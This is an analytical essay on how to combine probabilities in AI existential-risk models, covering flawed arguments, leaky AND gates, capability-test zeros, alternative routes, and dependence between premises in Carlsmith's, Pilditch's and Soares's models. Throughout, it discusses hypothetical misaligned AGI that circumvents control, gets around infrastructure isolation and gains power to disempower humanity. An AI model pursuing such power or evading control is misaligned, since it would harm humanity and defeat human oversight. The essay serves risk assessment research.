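In their example, an expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The expert's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the expert had said "impossible" instead, the total would still be one in a million.

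One in a thousand seems, if anything, a low guess at the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and plenty of flawed papers are never retracted. They also divide soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model built on it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. Soundness requires all three, so it is no more probable than the least probable of them.

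Their example of a bad model is the one American weapons designers used to predict the yield of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, in effect setting it to zero, but lithium-7 turned out to supply most of the energy.

The conclusion of a flawed safety argument can still hold, so P(disaster if unsound) can itself be tiny. An example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per step adds up to a 0.3% chance of a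 flaw somewhere. Part of the argument was that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when the machine had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is also the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what it is, so for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN they work backward from a tolerable risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability that the argument is flawed and a disaster happens must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such safety argument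 in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%, and they had seen no argument for a number that low.

The physicists had a reasonable defence, which was to use several independent arguments. In their 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes would decay almost at once, that they could not lose their electric charge if they didn't decay, and that if they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous ones would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it fails. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That cannot be the whole probability, because all the arguments could be wrong. If the chance of that were only one in a million, and the chance of disaster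 in that case were also one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger.

One objection is that doubt about an argument should be able to lower an estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but an estimate close to zero can barely fall, and an estimate of zero can't fall at all. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel. This reply works for pencils because there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping one would destroy the world, but it doesn't work for AGI because people have described such mechanisms in some detail.

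Suppose a reader of Pilditch's network concludes that susceptibility will be 0 because governments will isolate their critical systems, and is 90% confident in this argument. If the argument fails, the reader falls back on Pilditch's 20%, which gives a risk of 1.58%. The overall risk is then 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1.58%, or 0.16%. To bring it below 0.01%, the reader would need to be more than 99.3% confident that governments will isolate these systems, which is a strong claim about policy in 2070. The 20% fallback may also be too low, because if the isolation fails when AI systems learn to get around it, susceptibility is probably higher than that.

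Ord and colleagues say the correction matters mainly for very small probabilities, because they have in mind roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed. That would change a 10% estimate to perhaps 10.001%. The chance of a seriously flawed argument is surely far higher for AI forecasts, so the correction can matter even for an estimate of 1% or 2%, and it can raise or lower it. With a 10% chance that Pilditch's whole model is unsound, the total would be 1.9% if the risk in that case were 5%, and 1.4% if it were 0.

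### Leaks and the leaky AND gate

Doubt about the argument for a zero input changes P(S). A leak instead replaces a zero in the AND gate's table with a small probability that the outcome happens even though a supposedly necessary condition is false. An AND gate with at least one leak is called a leaky AND gate.

Medical networks have long used leaks. In the network tested in *Experimental analysis of large belief networks*, derived from a medical knowledge base called Internist-1, leak probabilities represent unlisted causes of a symptom, so a patient can have a cough without having any of the diseases in the model. Those leaks belong to a kind of OR gate, whereas a leak in an AND gate represents an unlisted way around one of the conditions.

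In Pilditch's four-row table for power, the natural place for a leak is the row with a viable design but no susceptible system. An AGI might still gain power there, for instance by persuading people to connect it to other systems or by acquiring resources that nobody counted as levers. Replacing the zero in that row with 5% raises the probability of power, given a viable design, from 20% to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The results below use his central values.

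| Probability of a susceptible system | No leak | 5% leak | 10% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.58% | 1.89% | 2.21% |
| 5% | 0.39% | 0.77% | 1.14% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.39% | 0.79% |

At Pilditch's 20% susceptibility, a 5% leak raises the risk by a fifth, which is well within the 1.25-point band he puts around his estimate. At 5% susceptibility the same leak nearly doubles the risk, and at 0 it is the only source of risk. A modeller can therefore leave out the leak without much harm if they think the premise is likely, but should spend most of their effort on it if they think the premise is nearly impossible, because most of the remaining risk then comes from the leak.

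The bottom row also shows that a certain zero with a 5% leak gives the same risk as a 5% premise with no leak. Readers cannot tell from the total which of these an analyst believes, though they call for different responses. Better isolation is the right response if settings might turn out to be susceptible, but it is not enough if an AGI might gain power despite perfect isolation.

For the same reason, an analyst should put each doubt in either the input or the leak, but not both, so that it isn't counted twice. Doubt about how connected the power grid is belongs in the input, and the possibility of a route that doesn't need the grid belongs in the leak.

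One can fairly object that nobody has measured these leaks and that 5% is only an illustration. Anyone who wants a high estimate can get one by putting leaks into enough cells, and with susceptibility at 0 the whole 0.39% would rest on a guess. But a zero is also a guess, and a much more confident one than 0.1%. An analyst can reasonably ask that every leak come with a description of the route it represents, so that other people can argue about whether the route exists. A leak without a route should be very small. A structural zero needs no leak, so Pilditch's rows for an AGI that nobody has built should stay as they are.

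### Inability arguments

AI risk assessments today most often close a gate by testing a model and finding that it cannot do something. Under this "inability argument", if a cyberattack requires a skill the model lacks, the model cannot carry out the attack, whatever anyone wants to do with it. The argument has the same structure as a conjunctive model with one premise at zero, and the zero comes from test results.

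Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. They also doubt that watching a model's outputs in a laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that tests rest on assumptions about the system's behaviour, and that one failed assumption can invalidate the whole safety assessment. They complain that evaluators often do not write these assumptions down.

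The UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models on a simulated computer network attack that takes 32 steps. No model had completed it until April 2026, when one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had assigned zero probability to AI models being able to carry out a long network attack from start to finish would have had to raise that number that month.

Ten failures in ten attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. If a model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The usual convention sets the upper limit at the p where this chance is 5%, which is the solution to (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

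The 26% is an upper limit and would be a poor best guess. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the test, gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of success on the next attempt. Suppose the other premises in an attack scenario multiply to 10%. The risk is then 0 if the capability is given a probability of zero, 0.8% under Laplace's rule, and 2.6% at the upper limit. An evaluator who reports only "0 out of 10" doesn't tell readers that they must choose among these estimates.

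Attackers also get more than ten tries. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. An attacker who runs it 100 times against similar targets has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since defenders can notice the first few and block the rest. But the test measures the chance of success per attempt, while the premise in a risk model is usually that somebody eventually succeeds.

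A long task can also hide progress, because it is itself a conjunction of steps. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, independently, it completes the whole task 3% of the time, and about 70% of ten-attempt tests would show no successes. At 96.3% per step, it would succeed in 30% of attempts, the rate seen in April 2026. An evaluator who records only whether the model finished could therefore see zero successes until a modest improvement per step raises the result to 3 out of 10. Counting how many steps each model completes gives earlier warning.

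None of these calculations covers later models. The 26% limit applies to the model that evaluators tested, with the tools and time they gave it. A risk model for 2070, or even for next year, needs the probability that some AI model will have the capability by then, and failures by older models are weak evidence about that when the newer ones are better.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees that certain events will not happen. These guarantees come from the design of the system, which engineers understand part by part, so they are much closer to structural zeros than to records of failed attempts. AI developers mostly cannot offer such guarantees, because they train their models on data and have no blueprint of the resulting internal logic. Touzet and colleagues want more research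 into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, a zero for what a model can do is empirical.

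## Whether a condition is really necessary

A very low probability for one condition makes the whole estimate low only if the outcome cannot happen without that condition. Analysts can define the outcome to include the condition, or they can claim as a matter of fact that the outcome cannot happen any other way. The first approach gives a structural zero, which is safe but may leave out harms that readers thought the estimate covered.

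An analyst can tell which kind of zero a table contains by imagining the harm happening while the condition is false. If the analyst would say "that doesn't count", the condition is necessary by definition. But if the analyst would say "that couldn't happen", that is a claim about the world, and someone should look for counterexamples.

### A safe zero and a narrower question

Pilditch's "viable design" means a design for an AGI that makes plans and understands what gaining power would achieve. Suppose no such design exists, and a military warning system that only classifies radar signals mistakes a flock of birds for missiles and sets off a nuclear war. AI helped cause that catastrophe, but Pilditch's network excludes it because he is estimating the probability of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned planning AGI. The zeros in his rows without a viable design are therefore justified.

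Pilditch's 1.58% covers only part of the risk from AI. If all other kinds of AI system together had an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, the total would be 2.56%, over 60% higher. His network would still be correct, but a reader who took 1.58% as the whole risk would underestimate it.

People can also disagree about which systems the definition should cover. Carlsmith limits his argument to systems with advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, worries about any AI that can carry out long and deep enough chains of thought to reach dangerous technologies. He thinks a system that only produces blueprints, which people then build themselves, already acts on the world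 and counts as planning.

To be consistent, a reader who agrees with Soares should widen "viable design" and raise its probability rather than replace Pilditch's zeros with small numbers. For example, adding ten percentage points for systems that produce blueprints raises that probability from 65% to 75% and the risk from 1.58% to 1.82%.

Carlsmith replies to Soares that strategic awareness is crucial to the argument that systems with many different goals would all find it useful to gain power. He therefore defines the systems he is concerned with as those to which that argument applies. Anyone who widens the definition to include other systems needs a separate reason to expect them to be dangerous, and can't simply reuse the probabilities that Carlsmith or Pilditch gave to the later premises.

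### Where the doubt about "susceptible" goes

In Pilditch's table for power, an AGI with a viable design in a susceptible system has the power to cause a catastrophe with probability 100%. He describes a susceptible system as one with enough "levers" for an AI to cause an existential catastrophe. If "enough" means enough for the AGI in question, the 100% is true almost by definition, because an AGI that plans, understands power and has enough levers would have the power to cause a catastrophe. The 20% for susceptibility then reflects all the doubt about whether an AGI could overpower humanity.

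That 20% then depends on how well people have connected or isolated their infrastructure, how capable the AGI is, and whether defenders could respond in time. For example, a grid with manual overrides might be enough for one system but useless to a weaker one. An expert on electricity networks can assess only some of these factors.

Alternatively, "susceptible" could mean only that the levers are physically within reach, and the doubt about using them could go into the power table. If the levers are within reach with probability 40%, and an AGI that can reach them has a 50% chance of managing to use them, the probability of power given a design is again 20%. The total risk doesn't change, but infrastructure engineers could work on the 40% and AI researchers on the 50%.

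Combining the two readings causes trouble. An analyst might survey power stations and ports, find that 20% of settings are exposed, and keep the 100%. That assumes without argument that every AGI that can reach a lever succeeds in using it. If the 100% should have been 50%, the risk would be 0.79%, half of Pilditch's figure. Pilditch puts a five-point band on the 100%, which makes sense if it is a forecast but not if it is a definition.

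### Alternative routes

If there is more than one way to an outcome, no condition that belongs to a single route is necessary for the outcome. The right model is then an OR gate. The outcome fails to happen only if every route fails, so with two independent routes of probability p and q:

P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

With two independent routes of 40% and 25%, the chance that both fail is 0.60 × 0.75 = 45%, so the outcome has a probability of 55%. Small routes also add up, since ten independent routes of 5% each give the outcome a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

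In an OR gate, setting q to zero leaves 1 − (1 − p) = p, so ruling out one route leaves the risk from the other. If either route is certain, the outcome is certain too. If the routes aren't independent, the formula no longer holds exactly, but the outcome's probability still lies between that of the likeliest route and the sum of the routes' probabilities. For 40% and 25%, that means between 40% and 65%.

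Most realistic cases mix the two gates. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that occurs if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if C3 does. Suppose the conditions are independent and have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. The joint route then has a probability of 20%, and the disaster has a probability of 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 28%. If C1 turns out to be impossible, the risk falls to 10%, not to zero, because C1 is necessary only for the route it shares with C2.

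In Pilditch's network, an independent route to power that needs no susceptible setting would raise the total by as much as a leak of the same size. But an analyst who draws the route as its own branch has to say what it consists of, and can give it its own premises.

Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that measures against one scenario may make another worse. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted parties helps against some dangers, but it may also help a small group concentrate power, which is a reason to spread access widely. Suppose the danger from wide access has a probability of 20% and the danger from concentrated power 10%, for a combined risk of 28%. If tight control lowers the first to 10% and raises the second to 20%, the combined risk is still 28%. A conjunctive model that covered only the danger from wide access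 would show the risk halving.

### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

Soares assigns about 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version, where Carlsmith assigns 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares's probabilities multiply to 77%, and Carlsmith's to 4.55%. Soares thinks even 77% is probably too low, partly because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, developers might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody found attractive to deploy.

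His larger objection concerns which side of the question deserves the AND gate. He set it out in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which he posted under the name So8res. Many people had told him that catastrophe sounded like a narrow target that humanity would have to be very unlucky to hit. Soares replies that survival is the narrow target, because it needs several things to go right together:

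- the state of the world has to allow somebody to use AI to make things safe, which includes giving a leading organisation enough time;
- researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, much of it before they have an AGI to study;
- the organisation that gets there has to be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and has to keep the technology from leaking.

Each item has its own list of sub-conditions. If survival requires all three items, failure on any one is enough for ruin, so ruin is an OR. Soares puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He gives no probabilities for the items, but if they were independent and each had about a 46% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be about 10%. A person can therefore reach his conclusion without being extremely pessimistic about any one item.

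Logic alone can't settle who is right, because Carlsmith's argument can be turned round in the same way, into six ways to survive. But one person can't accept both lists with both sets of numbers, because a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of survival leave 85% unaccounted for. So at least one list contains conditions that aren't necessary, or its numbers are wrong. Soares makes much the same point when he says the real difficulty is reconciling a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival.

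His own list doesn't fully pass the test, and he says so. Very good technical solutions might make up for a badly run organisation, so those two conditions are partly substitutes. Humanity might also avoid the problem in some other way, such as emulating human brains on computers before anyone builds an AGI, and he accepts that this chance sets a minimum for the probability of survival. Carlsmith had already raised this issue in his replies to the 2021 comments. He thinks an argument of this form depends mainly on how sure one is that survival needs every item on the list, and that this "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". A fairly mediocre research community could still solve an alignment problem that turned out to be easy.

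A commenter called titotal found a premise missing from Soares's argument. The step from "nobody aligned the AGI" to "ruin" holds only if a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity, and Soares gives no probability for that. He presents the risk as a pure OR of failed conditions, but ruin requires both a failed condition and an AGI victory, which is an AND. If humanity failed to meet his conditions with probability 90%, and a misaligned AGI then won half the time, the risk would be 45%.

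Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, answered that human scientific ability is a side effect of evolution and that machines should be able to surpass it easily. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in about three days and surpassed what people had learned about it in 2,500 years. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also treats this step as an OR gate, because an AGI that is good at science and engineering could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough.

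If that is right, the missing premise has a probability close to 100%, and including it barely lowers the estimated risk. But an OR gate helps only if each route is sufficient by itself. Someone who doubts that thinking fast is enough to defeat a world full of armed people will probably doubt that mathematical ability is enough, for the same reason. Ten such advantages therefore raise the probability much less than ten independent ones would.

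### One project and many

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks that a list of steps towards catastrophe prompts readers to ask whether one particular AI system would go wrong, when the question that matters is whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers it. He compares this to board games, where good players think about positions from which they can expect to win.

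Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises are 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35 to 40%. If the other routes are independent of Carlsmith's, this implies that their combined probability is between 7% and 14%.

Carlsmith agrees that a state in which no one deploys such systems matters, and that his report could have stressed it more. He resists building the argument around good outcomes in general, because that would bring in the misuse of well-behaved AI, disappointing but survivable futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. He also doubts that his premises miss much. The only missed scenarios he can think of are ones where incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail at it anyway, and he doesn't believe these make up close to half of the risk. Even if they made up half,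 his total estimate would only double.

One reply to Soares reconciles the two pictures by separating a single AGI project from the whole series of them. For the first AGI to cause a catastrophe, it must have goals that give it reasons to take over (35%), its makers must fail to align it (25%), it must get access to real resources (75%), and it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). Each figure assumes the earlier conditions are met, and the product is 5.25%. Much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% still give only 45%. According to the reply, a condition would be unnecessary if, for example, systems without goals could cause a catastrophe directly, or a misaligned system could cause one without ever gaining access to anything.

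Humanity will build more than one AGI, though, and has to survive them all. The projects therefore combine through an OR gate, and the reply estimates the overall risk at about 25%. Five independent projects with a 5.25% risk each would give 23.6%. The real calculation is messier because the reply predicts that later projects will be safer as developers gain experience and that the projects' outcomes will be strongly correlated.

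Pilditch's network has a single build proposition, so it leaves out this OR across several AGIs. His risk given a build is 4.9%, calculated by hand, and five independent AGIs at that rate would give 22%. But if all the AGIs operated in one shared world that is either susceptible or not, the total could not exceed 20%, however many there were. The 22% is possible only if each AGI enters its own setting. The number of AGIs and the conditions they share can therefore matter more than any of the percentages in the tables.

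### When nobody knows which gate applies

Barrett and Baum met this problem in their fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe. One of their six necessary conditions is that human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must fail. Below it they list measures that developers could build in before launch (safe goals, goals that stay stable as the AI improves itself, openness to correction during that process, and anything else) and measures that people could take while the AI is improving itself. They label two gates in this part of the tree "AND/OR?", where an ordinary fault tree would have an AND or an OR.

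Because the tree describes failures, an AND among the four built-in measures means the developers fail only if all four fail, so any one success is enough. That could be true if openness to correction lets people repair bad goals later. An OR means the developers fail if any one measure fails, so all four must succeed. That could be true if safe goals are useless unless they also stay stable. The gate that joins the built-in measures to the later ones could also be either an AND or an OR.

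Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability, as one would with an uncertain number. They don't calculate an example, but one could assume that each of the four built-in measures has a 50% chance of failing, that the measures taken during self-improvement together also have a 50% chance of failing, and that all five are independent.

| Gate among the four built-in measures | Gate joining them to the later measures | Probability that the attempt at safe goals fails |
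|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 3.1% |
| OR | AND | 46.9% |
| AND | OR | 53.1% |
| OR | OR | 96.9% |

The inputs are the same in every row, but the result ranges from 3% to 97%. If the four combinations are equally likely, the average is 50%, but an adviser given only that average wouldn't know how widely the results vary. Uncertainty bands on the inputs wouldn't show this either. Pilditch's simulation never varies the gates, so his band of 1.25 points doesn't reflect any uncertainty about whether they are right.

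*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies use the same minimum thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and derives these from models of how an attack would unfold. A cyberattack must pass through several phases, so the paper multiplies the probability of each phase given the earlier ones. It uses an OR gate for the phase of getting into the network, because an attacker can do so by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. The simulated network attack used to test AI models starts from one fixed way in, to keep the results comparable, so the success rate doesn't measure how well a model would do using other ways in.

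For biological weapons they again multiply the probabilities of a chain of stages, and again find that an attacker could complete some stages in more than one way. Giving such a stage a single small probability understates the chance of success, so a plain product is only a lower bound. They keep AND gates "only at genuine chokepoints" and put OR gates at two of the six stages. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, its probability is 27% rather than 10%, and two such stages raise the whole product about sevenfold.

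Real chokepoints are reassuring because AI help with the easy stages does little for an attacker stuck at a hard one. Anterola and colleagues think this reassurance is weaker than it looks where substitutes exist, and they expect it to fade as AI and laboratory automation lower barriers that now depend on hands-on skill. They concede that their choice of gates is a contested expert judgement and may depend on the attacker's skill. For example, a stage could be an OR gate for a well-funded team with several options but an AND gate for an amateur with only one.

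### Branches that people leave out

An analyst can account for unknown routes by adding a branch for "anything else". Barrett and Baum do this throughout their tree, with nodes such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". This works only if people give the branch a sensible probability, and experiments suggest that they don't.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 cars that wouldn't start belonged under each branch. Other participants saw a tree with three of the main branches removed. The causes on those branches could still stop a car from starting, so these participants should have put all of those cases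 under "all other problems".

Participants who saw the full tree put 7.8% of cases under "all other problems". One pruned tree left out three branches. Adding the shares that the first group gave to those branches makes 46.8%, which is what people who saw the pruned tree should have put under "all other problems". They put 14%, an increase of about 6 points instead of 39. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still grew by only about half as much as it should have. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

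Later researchers named this the pruning bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirmed that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they too failed to adjust completely. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three explanations: people might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the tree to be complete. The first was the main cause.

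AI risk is a harder case than cars, because no expert has ever seen the failure and nobody has the complete tree. The experiments give some reason to distrust Carlsmith's impression that his premises miss little, since people who have just worked through a detailed list have trouble judging what it omits. They give even more reason to ask what Pilditch's network leaves out, because it has no branch for other routes.

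Listing more routes can also bias the estimate. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave the same causes more weight when they were shown as two branches instead of one. A critic who divides one worry about AI into five can make ruin look more likely without identifying any new danger. Having several people list routes independently, then merging the duplicates before anyone assigns a number, would reduce both errors.

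## When premises depend on each other

An analyst can list every necessary condition and route and still get the wrong total, because the separate probabilities of several premises don't determine the probability that all of them hold. Suppose each of five premises has a probability of 80%. If they are independent, all five hold with probability 0.80⁵, or about 33%. If they depend on each other, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 80%.

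### What five probabilities leave open

In 100 equally likely cases, each premise fails in 20. If all five fail in the same 20 cases, they all hold in the other 80. If each fails in a different 20, the failures cover all 100 cases, so the five premises never all hold together.

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The upper limit, as before, is the probability of the least likely premise. The lower limit is the sum of the probabilities minus one less than the number of premises, or 0 if that is negative:

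max(0, P₁ + … + Pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n hold) ≤ min(P₁, …, Pₙ)

| Probability of each of five premises | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 80% | 0 | 32.8% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |

Dependence between premises hardly matters when every premise is nearly certain, but it matters a great deal when the probabilities are mid-range, as most are in AI risk models.

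If a single fact makes all five premises more likely, they tend to be true or false together, and this common cause often pushes the total towards the upper limit. Premises that work against each other push the total down. In Pilditch's network, for example, people have little incentive to build an AGI that they can see is dangerous.

The bounds apply to overall probabilities. If an analyst has made each number conditional on the earlier premises, as Carlsmith did, the product is exact and no bounds are needed. Readers therefore need to know which kind of number they have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates Carlsmith's six premises as unconditional claims and says so in a note. This does not weaken his argument, which disputes whether AI agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity and assigns no probabilities.

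The difference between conditional and unconditional probabilities would matter to someone who wanted to put numbers on Thorstad's version. If each of Carlsmith's premises can hold only when the earlier ones do, their unconditional probabilities are the running products of his percentages, falling from 65% for the first premise to 5.1% for the last. That 5.1% is already the probability that all six premises hold. Multiplying the six unconditional probabilities together gives 0.0026%, about 2,000 times too low.

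### One design premise behind four others

Pilditch's network shows the same mistake on a smaller scale. Four of its propositions (misaligned goal, circumvented control, power and build) cannot be true without a viable design, so each one's overall probability already includes the 65% chance that a design exists. The figures below are calculated by hand from his central values for 2070.

| Proposition | Overall probability |
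|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | 0.65 × 0.68 = 44.2% |
| Circumvented control | 0.65 × 0.68 = 44.2% |
| Power | 0.65 × 0.20 = 13.0% |
| Build | 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.762 = 32.2% |
| Catastrophe, if the other four hold | 65.9% |

The last row uses the overall probability of an incentive, which is 65.8%. This is a weighted average of 58.1% when there is a design and 80% when there isn't. The second figure is higher because people see nothing to worry about without a design. In the network, a catastrophe has a 95% probability with an incentive and 10% without one, so its overall probability comes to 65.9%.

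The product of the five rows is 0.54%, about a third of the 1.58% that the network gives. Nearly all of the gap comes from the design premise, which the product counts four times instead of once. Dividing out the three extra factors of 65% raises 0.54% to 1.96%. Two smaller corrections then bring it to 1.58%. There is less incentive for an AGI with all the dangerous features than for the average one, which lowers the result by about a fifth, and system blindness influences both goals and control, which raises it by 2%.

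In the original version of his post, *AI X-Risk Integrating on the Shoulders of Giants*, Pilditch warns that an estimate for one proposition may cover "hidden, unquantified parent propositions". His example is the probability that somebody builds an AGI, which includes unstated assumptions about computing power, design and incentives. Hidden parents cause a problem only when someone multiplies two estimates that share one.

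### Dependence among the inputs

Pilditch treats his five inputs as independent, but some of them probably aren't. Susceptibility is the clearest case, because a more capable AI is more useful, so people will connect it to more things, and it may also find ways to exert influence that a weaker system would miss. If susceptibility were 40% instead of 20% when a viable design exists, the risk would double from 1.58% to 3.15%.

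But that change is inconsistent with the rest of the model. If a design has a probability of 65%, and susceptibility has a probability of 40% given a design, then both hold in 26% of cases. The overall probability of susceptibility must therefore be at least 26%, but Pilditch gives it 20%. If the overall figure stays at 20%, the link is strongest when a system is susceptible only if a design exists. Susceptibility given a design is then 30.8%, and the risk is 2.4%. So anyone who argues for 40% is claiming both that susceptibility depends on a design and that it is more likely overall than Pilditch estimates.

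Opacity and system blindness may be linked too, because an organisation that doesn't understand its AI may well not understand its own systems either. Suppose every organisation that is blind to its system also has an opaque AGI, while the overall probabilities stay at 40% and 50%. The AGI is then most likely to be dangerous where nobody notices, which raises the risk to 1.90%.

Feasibility and design could share causes, such as the amount of money going into AI. If feasibility, design and susceptibility were as positively dependent as the Fréchet bounds allow, all three would hold in 20% of cases instead of 8.45%, and the risk would be 3.73%. If they were as negatively dependent as the bounds allow, all three would never hold at once and the risk would be 0. Negative dependence that strong is hard to believe here, but some positive dependence is quite plausible, so assuming independence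 probably makes Pilditch's figure somewhat too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that splitting a forecast into stages often makes an event look much less likely than it is. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the election forecaster, that divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% for each, Trump's chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

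In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's charges in full and answers them. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

The first criticism is that people multiply unconditional probabilities. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver estimated Trump's chances at the later stages from what he believed in 2015, when he should have imagined what he would believe after Trump had won the early ones. If a candidate has a 50% chance at each of the first three stages and, having survived them, a 90% chance at each of the last three, the total is 9%, compared with 2% if all six stages are 50%.

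Kaufman replies that his probabilities were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, his probability that the cryonics organisation goes out of business assumes that society hasn't collapsed first.

Yudkowsky's related objection is harder to answer. He says that even people who know they should condition don't update far enough when they only imagine the earlier stages coming true. Kaufman concedes that this is a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously. He had tried to allow for it by giving a low probability to a simulation of him being too expensive to run, because a world that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap, powerful computers.

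Suppose a reader gives equal weight to a gloomy view, on which each of five premises has a 95% chance of being true, and a cheerful view, on which each has a 65% chance. The premises are independent within each view, and each has an overall probability of 80%. Every premise that comes true is evidence for the gloomy view, which makes the remaining premises more likely. Conditional on the earlier premises being true, the five probabilities are 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%, and their product is 44%. After four premises have come true, the reader's weight on the gloomy view should have risen from 50% to 82%.

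This kind of common cause is easy to miss because it lies in the forecaster's own judgment, which the diagram leaves out. Someone who expects AI risk arguments to fail, and then imagines three of the steps holding, should also imagine having been wrong three times in a row when other people had predicted those steps. That is a reason to doubt the fourth step less, just as a trader who has lost money on three unrelated shares in three days has reason to hesitate over a fourth, even without knowing what went wrong.

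### Do reviewers' estimates move together?

Some evidence suggests that a general outlook shapes people's answers about AI. A 2023 analysis took the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his six premises, converted them to log odds, and calculated the correlation between each pair of premises across reviewers. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs, meaning that reviewers who gave a higher number to one premise tended to give a higher number to the other. If each pair independently had a 50% chance of a positive correlation, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

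The analyst put almost no trust in that figure, for good reasons. The 15 correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. The calculation left out one anonymous reviewer and spread Soares's numbers for his merged premises evenly over the original ones. The analyst also wondered whether the result would have been included in the write-up if it had pointed the other way.

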